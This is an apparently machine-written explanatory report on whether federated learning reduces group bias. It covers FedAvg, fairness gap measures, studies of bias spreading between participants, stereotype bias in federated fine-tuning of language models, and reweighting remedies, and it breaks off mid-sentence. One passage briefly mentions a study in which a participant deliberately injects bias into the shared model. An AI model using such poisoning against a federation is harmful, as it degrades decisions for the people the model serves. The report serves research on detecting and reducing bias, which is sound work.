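# Federated learning and fairness: whether organisations that train a model together can reduce its bias

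## How federated training works and how group fairness is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several holders keep separately. Each holder trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They intended it for mobile phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to copy into a data centre. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google was by then using it in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its "Hey Siri" voice recognition, and that researchers had proposed it for reinsurance, drug discovery and hospital records.

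Hospitals and banks are also interested in federated learning because it might reduce bias. A model that helps decide who gets a loan or a scan can treat men and women, or people of different races, unequally, often because it was trained on too little data about one group. (Sex, race and similar characteristics are called protected attributes.) A federation trains its model on data from a more varied population than any one member serves, so advocates expect the model to be less biased. Whether it is depends on how the training combines the members' contributions and on which of several measures of bias one uses.

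### Who takes part, and what they hope for

Federations of phones and federations of institutions use the same algorithm but differ in size and in how reliably their members take part. According to Avent and colleagues, a federation of phones can include up to ten billion devices. Each phone will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of the phones in any round fail or drop out. A federation of institutions typically has 2 to 100 members, which are nearly always online and can each take part in every round. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) also put the usual number at no more than a hundred in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*.

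For fairness, the more important difference is who is affected by the model's decisions. A phone's owner both supplies the data and uses the model. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) point out in *Fairness in Federated Learning* that in a federation of banks, the banks take part but their customers receive the decisions. A customer who is treated badly has no say in the federation. From here on, this report covers federations of institutions and uses "participant" to mean one such organisation.

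The law or a duty of confidentiality sometimes forbids participants from pooling their records in one place. Even where pooling is lawful, Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) note in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that it concentrates the computing costs, requires a long series of data-sharing agreements and creates a single point of failure for security. But the records that a good model needs are scattered. The United States had over 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, and California, the state with the most, had only about 10% of them.

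The argument that federated training can reduce bias starts from the fact that data on different groups is spread across organisations. Suppose a hospital has few Black patients. A model trained there has few examples from which to learn how a disease presents in Black patients, and a better training method cannot supply more. A hospital in another city has many Black patients but perhaps lacks the elderly rural patients whom the first hospital sees every day. Neither can hand over its records. Federated training would give both hospitals a model that has learned from both sets of patients, so each hospital's data would help fill the gaps in the other's. *FairFedMed* (2025), a benchmark for medical imaging, describes this as the "structural potential" of federated learning to promote fairness between groups, and the review *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*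 also cites the benefit of larger and more diverse pools of data.

The argument is good, but Ellrott and colleagues identify a gap in it. If each site has only one or two cases of a rare event, federated training cannot combine them into a larger set, as pooling the data would. Differences in how sites collect their data also persist, and are harder to spot when nobody can look at all the records together. Adding sites may therefore fail to improve the model. A minority with only a handful of records at each hospital presents much the same problem.

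### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps so as to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. In federated training a coordinating computer, the server, holds the shared parameters and never sees a record. The standard method, which McMahan and colleagues named federated averaging (FedAvg), repeats the following round, often hundreds of times:

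1. The server sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to the participants.
2. Each participant $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own $n_k$ records. For each small batch $b$ of records it computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and takes a step that way: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes through its records it has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
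3. Each participant returns its version, or just the difference from $w_t$, to the server.
4. The server averages the versions, weighting each by its participant's share of all $n$ records, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Many systems add protection at the third and fourth steps, because updates can leak information about the records used to compute them. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates, and differential privacy adds noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result.

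The goal of all this is to minimise

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w),$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on participant $k$'s records. Since $F_k$ is itself a sum over $n_k$ records divided by $n_k$, the two factors of $n_k$ cancel and every record in the federation counts equally. The objective is exactly the one that ordinary training on the pooled records would have.

In theory, a federated model and a pooled model have the same training objective. If every participant took a single step using all of its records, the average of the results would equal one step on the pooled data. But exchanging parameters after every step is slow, so in FedAvg each participant takes many steps before the server averages the results. During those steps, each participant's copy of the model moves towards parameters that fit its own data, and averaging models that have moved apart is not guaranteed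 to give a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every participant starts each round with the same model. However, both sets of 600 were random draws from one source, so they were more alike than the records of two hospitals in different cities would be.

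Suppose a federation has two lenders, one with 9,000 records and one with 1,000, so their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Local training raises one parameter by 0.2 at the large lender and lowers it by 0.6 at the small lender. The server combines these changes as 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the shared parameter goes up even though the small lender's change was three times as large. The training objective uses the same weights, so a change that lowers the large lender's average loss by 0.01 improves the objective even if it raises the small lender's by 0.08.

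If the large lender's records are also biased, perhaps because its past decisions disfavoured women, the weighting carries that bias into the shared model, as Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021) observe in *FairFed*. Equal weights are a common alternative, according to Hamman and Dutta (2023) in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*. Each lender then has a weight of 0.5, and each record at the small lender counts nine times as much as a record at the large one. This helps a minority concentrated at the small lender, but not a group that makes up 5% of the records at both lenders, since its share of the total weight is 5% under either scheme.

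### Measuring the gap between groups

Group fairness requires a model's decisions or error rates to be similar across groups defined by a protected attribute. It can be measured in several ways, and the same model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Here, $\hat{Y}=1$ denotes a favourable decision, $Y=1$ denotes a person who merits one (for example, someone who would repay a loan), and $A$ denotes the protected attribute, with values $a$ and $a'$.

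The demographic parity gap compares rates of favourable decisions and ignores merit:

$$\left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a')\right|$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people who merit the favourable decision, which amounts to comparing true positive rates:

$$\left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a', Y=1)\right|$$

The equalised odds gap looks also at the people who do not merit it. It is the larger of the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates:

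$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a', Y=y)\right|$$

With more than two groups, the gap is the largest that any pair of groups shows.

Consider a lender with 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 50 in each group are creditworthy.

| | Men | Women | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all 100 | 60 | 45 | 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 |
| Approved, of the 50 creditworthy | 45 | 36 | 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 |
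| Approved, of the other 50 | 15 | 9 | 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 |

The demographic parity gap is 0.15 and the equal opportunity gap is 0.18. The equalised odds gap is also 0.18, the larger of 0.18 and 0.12.

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. They objected that a model can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, so long as the percentages match. If the lender in the table approved 15 more women who would not repay, 60 women would get loans and the demographic parity gap would vanish, but creditworthy women would still have a 72% chance of approval against 90% for creditworthy men. Hardt and colleagues also objected that when repayment rates differ between groups, a perfect predictor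 would violate demographic parity, though it would always satisfy equalised odds.

Measuring equal opportunity or equalised odds requires knowing each person's true outcome. A lender can count its approvals by sex from its own files, but it seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Benchmark datasets include everyone's true outcome, which makes both kinds of fairness look easier to measure than they are.

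Software libraries can calculate the same fairness measure differently. Fairlearn, an open-source library for measuring fairness, reports the larger of the two differences as its equalised odds figure, which is 0.18 for the lender above. The comparable function in AIF360, another such library, subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's and averages the two results, which gives −0.15. Figures from papers that used different libraries are therefore not safe to compare without checking the formula.

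Unlike a single lender, a federation has to choose whose applicants to count. A local gap is any of the three gaps measured on one participant's people. A global gap is the same quantity measured on all participants' people together. A federation of ten banks has ten local gaps and one global gap for each measure. Ezzeldin and colleagues note that local and global gaps are equal if all the participants serve statistically identical populations. They can differ where populations differ, so a low global gap does not guarantee a low local gap at any particular bank. Both gaps matter. In the hospital network that *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses as its example, a global requirement helps disadvantaged groups across the network, while each hospital uses the model on its own patients and is legally accountable for the results.

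### Three aims that share the word "fairness"

Many papers on "fair federated learning" have nothing to do with sex or race. Taik and colleagues sorted 121 papers into four families of fairness definitions. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists seven notions of fairness, one of which concerns how long participants wait for their incentive payments. Apart from group fairness, the two aims that matter for federations of institutions are similar accuracy for every participant and rewards in proportion to contribution.

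Participant parity is the aim that the shared model should work about equally well for every participant. The best-known method is q-FFL, from Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*. It replaces the FedAvg objective with

$$f_q(w) = \sum_{k} \frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k^{\,q+1}(w),$$

where $p_k$ is the participant's ordinary weight and $q$ is a dial. At $q=0$ this is plain FedAvg. Raising the loss to a higher power makes large losses count for more, so that in effect each participant's weight becomes $p_k F_k^{\,q}$. Go back to the lenders with 9,000 and 1,000 records, and suppose that the average loss is 0.2 at the large one and 0.6 at the small one. With $q=1$ their shares of influence shift from 90 and 10% to 75 and 25%. With $q=2$ they are equal. In experiments on federated datasets the method cut the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on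 average, at no cost to average accuracy.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, pursue the same aim by giving up on a single model. Each participant trains a personal model $v_k$ alongside the shared model $w^*$, minimising

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left\|v_k - w^*\right\|^2.$$

The second term penalises distance from the shared model. With $\lambda = 0$ each participant trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows the personal models converge on the shared one. A participant whose people differ from the rest can keep a model that fits them and still benefit from the shared training.

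Neither method uses a protected attribute, and Li and colleagues say that their goal differs from protecting one. The lender in the table above decides correctly in 157 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 78.5%. If every lender in a federation had exactly that table, participant parity would be perfect because they would all have the same accuracy, but every lender would also have an equal opportunity gap of 0.18 between men and women. Participant parity can help a minority that is concentrated at a badly served participant, but it does not reduce a bias that all the participants share.

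Proportional reward, which many papers call collaborative fairness, has a commercial motive. Under FedAvg, all participants receive the same model regardless of what they contribute, and a bank that has spent heavily on good data may not want to share the resulting model with a competitor that has not. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) therefore proposes giving better models to participants who make better contributions, and *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) measures success by the correlation between what participants contribute and what they receive.

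This aim can work against reducing bias. In one formal version, from *Models of fairness in federated learning* (2021), a participant $i$ with fewer records than participant $j$ must have an error rate no greater than $\alpha \cdot (n_j/n_i)$ times that of $j$. With $\alpha = 1$, the smaller of the two lenders may have an error rate nine times that of the larger. If the small lender is the one that serves an immigrant neighbourhood, its customers get worse decisions because it has less data, under a rule that the literature calls fair. Taik and colleagues describe the general fault as confusing protection of the system with protection of its users.

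### What to compare a federated model with

To tell whether federation helped, we can compare the federated model's equalised odds gap, say 0.20, with the gaps of two other models. A standalone model, trained on one participant's data, shows what that participant would have had without joining. A pooled model, trained on everyone's data in one place, shows what the same data could have achieved if records did not have to stay with each participant.

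Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, put this into a formula. Write $\Delta(\theta, D_k)$ for the gap that a model $\theta$ shows on participant $k$'s people. The fairness benefit of federated learning for that participant is

$$\Delta(\theta_k, D_k) - \Delta(\theta_g, D_k),$$

where $\theta_k$ is the participant's standalone model and $\theta_g$ the federated one. A positive number means that joining narrowed the gap. Adding and subtracting the gap of the pooled model splits this benefit into the effect of wider data (standalone minus pooled) and the effect of federated training itself (pooled minus federated).

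They tested the comparison on US census data, with 51 participants representing the 50 states and Puerto Rico, each with 1,000 records for training and 2,000 for testing. The table gives the average of the participants' local equalised odds gaps for two of the tasks: predicting employment, with groups defined by race, and predicting income, with groups defined first by race and then by sex. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

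| Task and attribute | Standalone | Pooled | Federated | Effect of wider data | Effect of federated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 | +0.131 | +0.006 |
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 | +0.028 | −0.036 |
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 | −0.031 | −0.021 |

For employment and race, pooling the data cut the gap by a third, and federated training kept all of that gain. For income and race, pooling narrowed the gap modestly, but federated training lost the improvement. The federated gap was slightly wider than the standalone one, but the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the safe reading is that the participants gained nothing. For income and sex, federated training left the participants with a clearly wider gap than training alone. The pooled model also had a wider gap, but its results varied so much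 between runs that it is uncertain how much of the increase came from pooling the data and how much from federated training.

None of this is visible in the accuracy figures. On the income task, accuracy was 73.8% for standalone models, 78.5% for the federated model and 78.7% for the pooled model. A participant that looked only at accuracy would conclude that federation had delivered nearly all the benefit of pooling.

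A participant needs the standalone model to tell whether it should have joined the federation. Only a comparison with the pooled model can show whether a disappointing gap comes from the data, in which case a better algorithm may not help much, or from the way the federation trained on it. Researchers can build all three models because they simulate federations with public data that they hold in full. A working federation exists because its members cannot pool their records, so they cannot build the pooled model. A bank in such a federation can still compare the shared model with its own on its own customers, provided that it records the protected attribute.

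## How averaging spreads bias between organisations

A participant that trains on biased records returns a biased update. FedAvg averages that update into the shared model, so every other participant receives some of the bias, even if its own records are sound. Chang and Shokri call this bias propagation in their census study, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023. Their evidence is strongest for income prediction. They also claim that federated training produces more bias than pooled training, but their results support this on only some tasks.

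### Four tasks and seven comparisons

The 51 census participants worked on three tasks: predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether they had public health insurance, and whether they had a job. Chang and Shokri measured gaps between men and women and between nine racial groups. They used a small neural network with one hidden layer and repeated each experiment five times.

A fourth task used CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The model had to judge whether the person in each photograph was young, and Chang and Shokri measured the gap between men and women. They divided the photographs among the participants at random, so each participant had a similar mix of faces.

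Every census participant had the same number of records, so FedAvg gave each the same weight, 1/51. Any harm from averaging in the census tasks therefore cannot have come from large participants having more weight than small ones.

The table gives the equalised odds gaps, averaged over the participants. A negative number in the last column means that the federated model was more biased than the pooled one.

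| Task and attribute | Standalone | Pooled | Federated | Effect of federated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 | −0.036 |
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 | −0.021 |
| Health insurance, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 | +0.009 |
| Health insurance, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 | +0.005 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 | +0.006 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.000 |
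| Age from a face, sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 | −0.042 |

Joining the federation cut the gap by 29 to 37% on health insurance and employment, compared with training alone. But it widened the gap by more than a third on income by sex and by about a fifth on faces.

### Is federated training more biased than pooled training?

Chang and Shokri state without qualification in their abstract that participants experience more bias in federated learning than they would in pooled training, and they attribute the difference to the algorithm. Chang repeated the point in a plain-language summary of the paper in December 2023, calling the bias "intrinsic to the algorithm itself".

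The table supports the claim in three of its seven rows. In three others the federated gap was slightly narrower than the pooled one, and in employment by sex the two were equal. For demographic parity, the federated gap was wider in four of the seven rows, but in one of them by only 0.001.

The spread of the five runs gives a standard error for each difference between the federated and pooled gaps, which is roughly how far chance alone would shift it. The difference is more than three standard errors on income by race and on faces, but only one and a half on income by sex, the task that Chang and Shokri analyse most closely. Their results establish that federated training can add bias of its own, but not that it generally does.

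The income task may stand out because the proportions of each group varied considerably from one participant to another, while on the health insurance and employment tasks they were similar. *Questionable Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) also concludes that differences between participants' data make federated learning "highly vulnerable" to unfairness. This explanation fits how FedAvg works, since copies of a model drift further apart when they train on different populations. But it cannot be complete, because the largest effect in the table came from the face photographs, which were divided at random and so did not differ systematically between participants.

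Some of the effect may come from differences in the training settings rather than from averaging. Both kinds of model made 200 passes through the data. One pass through the 51,000 pooled records took about 1,600 consecutive steps, whereas a participant took about 32 steps before the server averaged the results. The pooled model therefore trained for some 50 times as many consecutive steps. On health insurance and employment it also took smaller steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 compared with 0.1 for the federated model.

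On the income task, replacing FedAvg with four other federated algorithms (FedNova, FedProx, FedOpt and Mime) barely changed the gap by sex, which was 0.198 with FedAvg and 0.199 to 0.203 with the others. A fifth, Scaffold, reduced the gap to 0.099, but its accuracy was 69.5%, below the 73.8% that participants achieved on their own.

Evidence from medical data is mixed. Chang and Shokri also trained a model to classify skin lesions at four medical centres, each with 1,500 training images. The gap in accuracy between men and women was wider under FedAvg than under standalone training at all four centres. At the third centre, for example, it rose from 0.06 to 0.13. However, the federated model was also less accurate than the standalone model at every centre, and at the fourth its accuracy was 54%, compared with 72% for the standalone model. FedAvg had failed to train a good classifier, and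 a hospital would reject such a model for its low accuracy alone.

Federated training worked better in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, which compares three federated models with a pooled model at two hospital centres in Florida. All four models showed similar patterns of performance across groups defined by sex, race and age. At both centres, the federated models performed differently for men and women in predicting sepsis, cardiovascular complications and blood clots, but the pooled model followed a similar pattern, so averaging is unlikely to be the cause. However, a federation of two centres leaves less scope for one participant's bias to reach others than a federation of 51.

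### Which participants gain and which lose

The averages in the table hide large differences between participants. On income by sex, nearly all participants got a more accurate model by joining, and by similar amounts. For most, the gap between men and women also widened, but by widely varying amounts. Chang and Shokri found that participants with the most biased standalone models tended to get a fairer model from the federation, while those with the least biased standalone models got a less fair one. The correlation was strong for both race and sex (p < 0.0001).

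Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the fairness benefit is the standalone gap minus the federated gap, so the standalone gap appears on both sides of the correlation. Suppose the shared model has a gap of 0.20 at every participant. A participant with a standalone gap of 0.35 gains 0.15, and one with a standalone gap of 0.08 loses 0.12. The correlation is then perfect, whatever caused the shared model's gap. Chance also strengthens the correlation, because a participant whose standalone gap was wide through bad luck will tend to have a narrower gap with any other model. The correlation therefore describes well which participants gain and which lose, but it is weak evidence that bias spread from one participant to another.

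Within each round, the demographic parity gap narrowed when the least biased participant trained the shared model on its own records, and the next averaging step undid the improvement. At the most biased participant, local training widened the gap and averaging narrowed it again. Averaging pulled both participants towards a common level of bias, which helped the most biased one and harmed the least biased one.

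A larger set of experiments has since reproduced the main result on income. Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2025), in *FeDa4Fair*, divided census records among the same 51 participants and compared plain FedAvg with each participant's local model. Most participants had a wider demographic parity gap with FedAvg than with their local model, both by race and by sex. Results were mostly similar on Dutch census data, with sex and marital status as the protected attributes.

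However, their experiments are less natural than those of 2023. To create a harder test, Heilmann and colleagues increased the bias by deleting records from 31 of the 51 participants. Their main local models were also ensembles of decision trees, which differ in kind from the models that FedAvg averages, although the trend held with logistic regression. They trained no pooled model, so their results cannot separate the effect of wider data from that of federated training.

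A second version of the income data used five racial categories instead of two. Federated training slightly reduced the overall disparity by race, but often changed which group suffered the largest disparity. For more participants than before, that group was the small residual category "Others". A participant that tracked only the size of its largest disparity would see a modest improvement and miss that it now affected a smaller group.

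### Measuring one participant's influence on the others

To test directly whether bias travels, Chang and Shokri removed one participant's update from the average and measured what happened to everyone else. In round $t$, let $\theta_t$ be the usual average of all the updated models, and let $\theta_{t,-i}$ be the average without participant $i$. The influence of participant $i$ on participant $j$ over $T$ rounds is

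$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j)\right],$$

where $\Delta$ is again the gap that a model shows on $j$'s people. Suppose that a bank's gap is 0.20 under the full average and 0.19 when the server leaves out a certain competitor. The competitor scores −0.01 for that round, because its update made the bank's gap wider. A positive total means that $i$ made the model fairer for $j$ over the course of training.

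On the income task, participants with more biased standalone models had a more negative average influence on the federation, and the correlation was strong. The least biased participants had a positive influence. The harm done by the five most biased participants built up steadily during training rather than in a few rounds.

This is better evidence for bias propagation than the pattern of gains and losses, because it compares two averages that differ only in whether one participant contributed. But the measure removes a participant for only one round at a time. The model at the start of round 100 already reflects 99 rounds of that participant's updates, and leaving the participant out of the hundredth average does not erase them. To learn what would have happened if the participant had never joined, a federation would have to train again without it. The measure also requires each participant's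 separate update, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

The influence scores and the pattern of gains and losses suggest an incentive problem. The participants that do most to make the model fairer for others tend to receive a less fair model themselves. If they notice and leave, the remaining participants will be more biased on average, and the shared model will probably get worse.

FedAvg cannot limit a biased participant's influence, because it weights each participant only by how many records it holds. *Fairis* (2026) demonstrates this with federations of three lenders or similar participants, one of which deliberately injects bias. Under FedAvg, the attacker's weight stayed equal to its share of the data, which was 39.5% on one credit dataset. Researchers have proposed many remedies. In *When the Server Steps In*, for example, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest that the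 server correct each average with an extra update of its own.

### Where the model stored the bias

To find out how the bias spread, Chang and Shokri examined the models for the income task. They first used integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. It gradually changes a person's record from a baseline to its real values and adds up the effect of each input along the way. For sex, the baseline was the opposite sex.

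Sex had a larger effect on the predictions than any other input. On average, it pushed predictions towards high income for men and away from it for women, while the other inputs had similar effects for both. The gap therefore came mainly from the model's direct use of sex, and little of it came from other differences between men and women.

Pooled training gradually weakened the model's dependence on sex, while standalone training at the most biased participant strengthened it. The federated model ended up in between, and its dependence on sex barely changed after about 100 rounds.

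The first layer of a neural network multiplies each input by a set of parameters. If the parameters that multiply sex are large, a person's sex can change the prediction a great deal. Local training enlarged these parameters at the most biased participant and shrank them at the least biased one. The server then averaged the participants' parameters and sent every participant the averages.

A small number of participants can dominate such an average, even when all have equal weight. Suppose 5 of the 51 participants each raise one of these parameters by 1.0 and the other 46 each lower it by 0.1. The average change is (5 × 1.0 − 46 × 0.1) / 51, or about +0.008. The shared model becomes slightly more sensitive to sex, even though about nine in ten participants lowered the parameter. Over 200 rounds, such small shifts can add up.

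The finished model had 1,792 parameters, 104 of which related to sex. Chang and Shokri then multiplied those 104 by a constant, left the rest unchanged and measured the model again.

| Change to the 104 parameters | Equalised odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 0.217 | 78.5% |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 77.9% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 67% |

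When Chang and Shokri shrank 6% of the parameters, the equalised odds gap fell by about three-quarters and accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Enlarging the same parameters brought the gap close to its maximum of 1. Scaling other parameters in the first layer hardly changed the gap.

The test proves that the model's bias depended on these parameters, but not that averaging put the bias there. A standalone model that takes sex as an input would presumably store its bias in the same place. The evidence linking the bias to federation is the earlier observation that biased participants enlarge these parameters during local training, and that the parameters remain enlarged after averaging.

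Another of their experiments, which changed the local training, also supports that link. Each participant reweighted its records to balance the combinations of sex and income, so that the model would no longer learn from them to associate the two. The shared model's gap by sex fell from 0.198 to 0.045, with an accuracy of 78.1%. Its gap by race stayed about the same, at 0.521 compared with 0.514 under plain FedAvg.

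### When the model sees only proxies

All the census models took the protected attribute as an input. Many organisations are not allowed to use sex or race as inputs, and a model that never receives a person's sex has no parameters for that input. But it can still learn a bias from proxies, which are inputs that correlate with the protected attribute, as postcode often does with race. Chang and Shokri acknowledged this limit and left it to future work to find which parameters carry the bias in such models.

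Proxies would probably make the bias harder to remove. The parameters that respond to postcode also capture useful information, such as local wages, so dividing them by ten would reduce accuracy more than dividing the parameters for sex would. The bias might also be spread thinly over occupation, working hours and many other inputs, and then there would be no small set of parameters to shrink.

It is harder to predict whether proxies would also reduce the spread of bias. A postcode that indicates a Black neighbourhood in one state gives a lender in another state no information, so what one participant learns from it may do little harm elsewhere. But some occupations are mostly female almost everywhere, and a participant that learned to score people in them lower could spread that bias to the whole federation.

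The face task gives some evidence that averaging can increase bias without an explicit protected attribute. The model's only input was a photograph, which could reveal a person's sex, but no single input represented it. The gap was still wider with federated training (0.264) than with pooled training (0.222). Chang and Shokri also tried two uneven divisions of the photographs, one in which half of the participants held most of the pictures of older women and another in which a single participant held half of those pictures. Both times, the more biased participants gained from joining and the less biased ones lost, as on the income task.

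It is still largely unclear whether plain averaging spreads bias through proxies in tabular data, such as a bank's or an employer's records. In *Benefits of the Federation?*, Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) removed sex, marital status and race from the inputs, which they named as a difference from the 2023 study. They trained models for 20 of the census participants, with up to 20,000 records each, and again found that some participants gained from joining and others lost. But every federation they tested used a method for reducing bias, so their results do not show the effect of plain averaging.

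The text used to train language models has no column for sex or race either. In *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of biased participants had a surprisingly large effect. They set up federations of three participants that fine-tuned a ready-made model, training it further on their own text. Participants with clean data used ordinary instructions and answers, while biased participants used answers full of stereotypes about gender, race, religion and other characteristics.

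The researchers then tested each model on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence in 50% of pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each model was from 50% after training with FedAvg, so lower is better.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No biased participants | One of three | Two of three | All three |
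|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 19.72 | 18.24 | 21.06 | 19.83 | 20.29 |
| Mistral | 18.91 | 17.75 | 19.79 | 18.89 | 18.87 |
| Phi 3 | 17.04 | 16.67 | 18.82 | 18.19 | 17.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15.46 | 14.35 | 17.52 | 16.89 | 17.31 |

With one biased participant out of three, LLaMA 3 scored 21.06, which is worse than with three biased participants. If averaging only diluted the bias, one biased participant would have about a third of the effect of three, and the score would be about 18.9. The differences between one biased participant and three are small, from 0.2 to 1.3 points on CrowS-Pairs, and each score is an average of only three runs, but all four models scored worse with one. Zhao and colleagues found the same ordering under FedAvg on a second test of stereotypes, StereoSet.

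*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on adapting large general-purpose models, offers one possible explanation. When participants are biased in different directions, their updates conflict, and averaging can produce a model more biased than any single participant's. This fits the language-model results only loosely, because the two clean participants had no opposing bias. But their updates still differed from the biased participant's, and averaging models that have diverged can have unpredictable effects.

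The same experiments are also evidence against the general claim of 2023. With biased text throughout, ordinary fine-tuning of all LLaMA 3's parameters gave a CrowS-Pairs score of 21.22, while federated training gave 20.29 with FedAvg and 19.54 with FedAdam, a variant that adapts the size of the server's steps. The federated models were therefore less biased, although they may just have learned less from the biased text.

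## Training methods that enforce group fairness

Plain FedAvg does not measure or limit the gap between groups. Researchers have added corrections at every stage of a training round: to the participants' own records, to the weights in the average, to the objective, and to the shared model after averaging. The methods differ in how much information the server needs about the people each participant serves. Several of them work poorly when a participant serves almost nobody from one group.

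### Correction by each participant

Reweighting is the simplest correction. Before training starts, each record gets a weight that determines how much it counts in the loss. For a record from group $s$ with outcome $y$, the weight is

$$W(s,y) = \frac{n_s \, n_y}{n \, n_{s,y}},$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $n_s$ the number from that group, $n_y$ the number with that outcome, and $n_{s,y}$ the number with both. Combinations that are rarer than they would be if group and outcome were unrelated get a weight above 1.

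Suppose a lender's records show that it approved 400 of 800 men and 40 of 200 women. Each approved woman's record gets a weight of (200 × 440) / (1,000 × 40) = 2.2, and each refused woman's gets 0.7. The weights for men are 0.88 if approved and 1.12 if refused. After weighting, the approval rate is 44% for both sexes, so sex alone no longer predicts refusal in the data used to train the model.

*Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (Abay, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adapted reweighting to federations in two ways. In local reweighting, each participant computes the weights from its own counts and shares neither with the server. In global reweighting, the participants send the server their counts for each combination of group and outcome, with some noise added for privacy, and the server computes one set of weights for everyone.

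One study tested local reweighting on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. With the records divided evenly among eight participants, the method brought all four fairness measures within the study's acceptable range for both sex and race, and accuracy stayed about the same. Bias fell considerably even when only two participants reweighted their records, so the method does not depend on everyone's cooperation.

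Local reweighting fails when a participant serves only one group. If everyone at a participant belongs to group $s$, then $n_s = n$ and $n_{s,y} = n_y$, so every weight is 1. For example, the same 1,000 loan applicants could be split between a lender that serves the 800 men and approves half of them, and a lender that serves the 200 women and approves a fifth. Neither lender's records show a difference between men and women, so neither lender corrects anything, and the shared model can learn the difference in the lenders' approval rates as a difference between the sexes. Global reweighting would still give an approved woman a weight of 2.2.

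Abay and colleagues confirmed this with two participants of 3,735 records each. When one had only men's records and the other only women's, local reweighting had little or no effect. When 1% of each participant's records came from the other sex, reweighting worked, and most of the measures were within the acceptable range. This is probably because sex was an input to the model. With about 37 women in its records, the participant with mostly men could separate the effect of sex from the general level of income in its data, and the weights could then remove that effect.

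But some participants will have fewer than 37 women. Suppose a lender had 500 applicants, 5 of them women, and approved 250, including one woman. Her record gets a weight of 2.5, and the whole correction depends on her circumstances. If the lender had approved none of the five women, it would have no approved woman's record to weight up.

Results on census data fit this explanation. Ezzeldin and colleagues trained an income model with the same 51 states and territories as Chang and Shokri, and compared white people with everyone else. The white share of the records ranged from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont. Local reweighting left the equal opportunity gap slightly wider than plain FedAvg (0.066 compared with 0.062). Yu and colleagues also found that local reweighting widened the equalised odds gap by race on their income task, from 0.340 to 0.366, but narrowed the gap by sex from 0.061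 to 0.048. Chang and Shokri had even better results when they reweighted by sex. Every state has similar numbers of men and women, so a state's own counts by sex are a reasonable guide to the national ones, but its counts by race often are not.

Global reweighting solves this problem but requires participants to disclose how many people in each group they approved and refused. Cryptographic methods can compute the weights from encrypted counts. The server also has to recompute the weights whenever a participant joins or leaves, because the totals change.

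A participant can also correct the loss instead of the records. In the version that Abay and colleagues tested, each participant adds a penalty $\eta R$ to its loss, where

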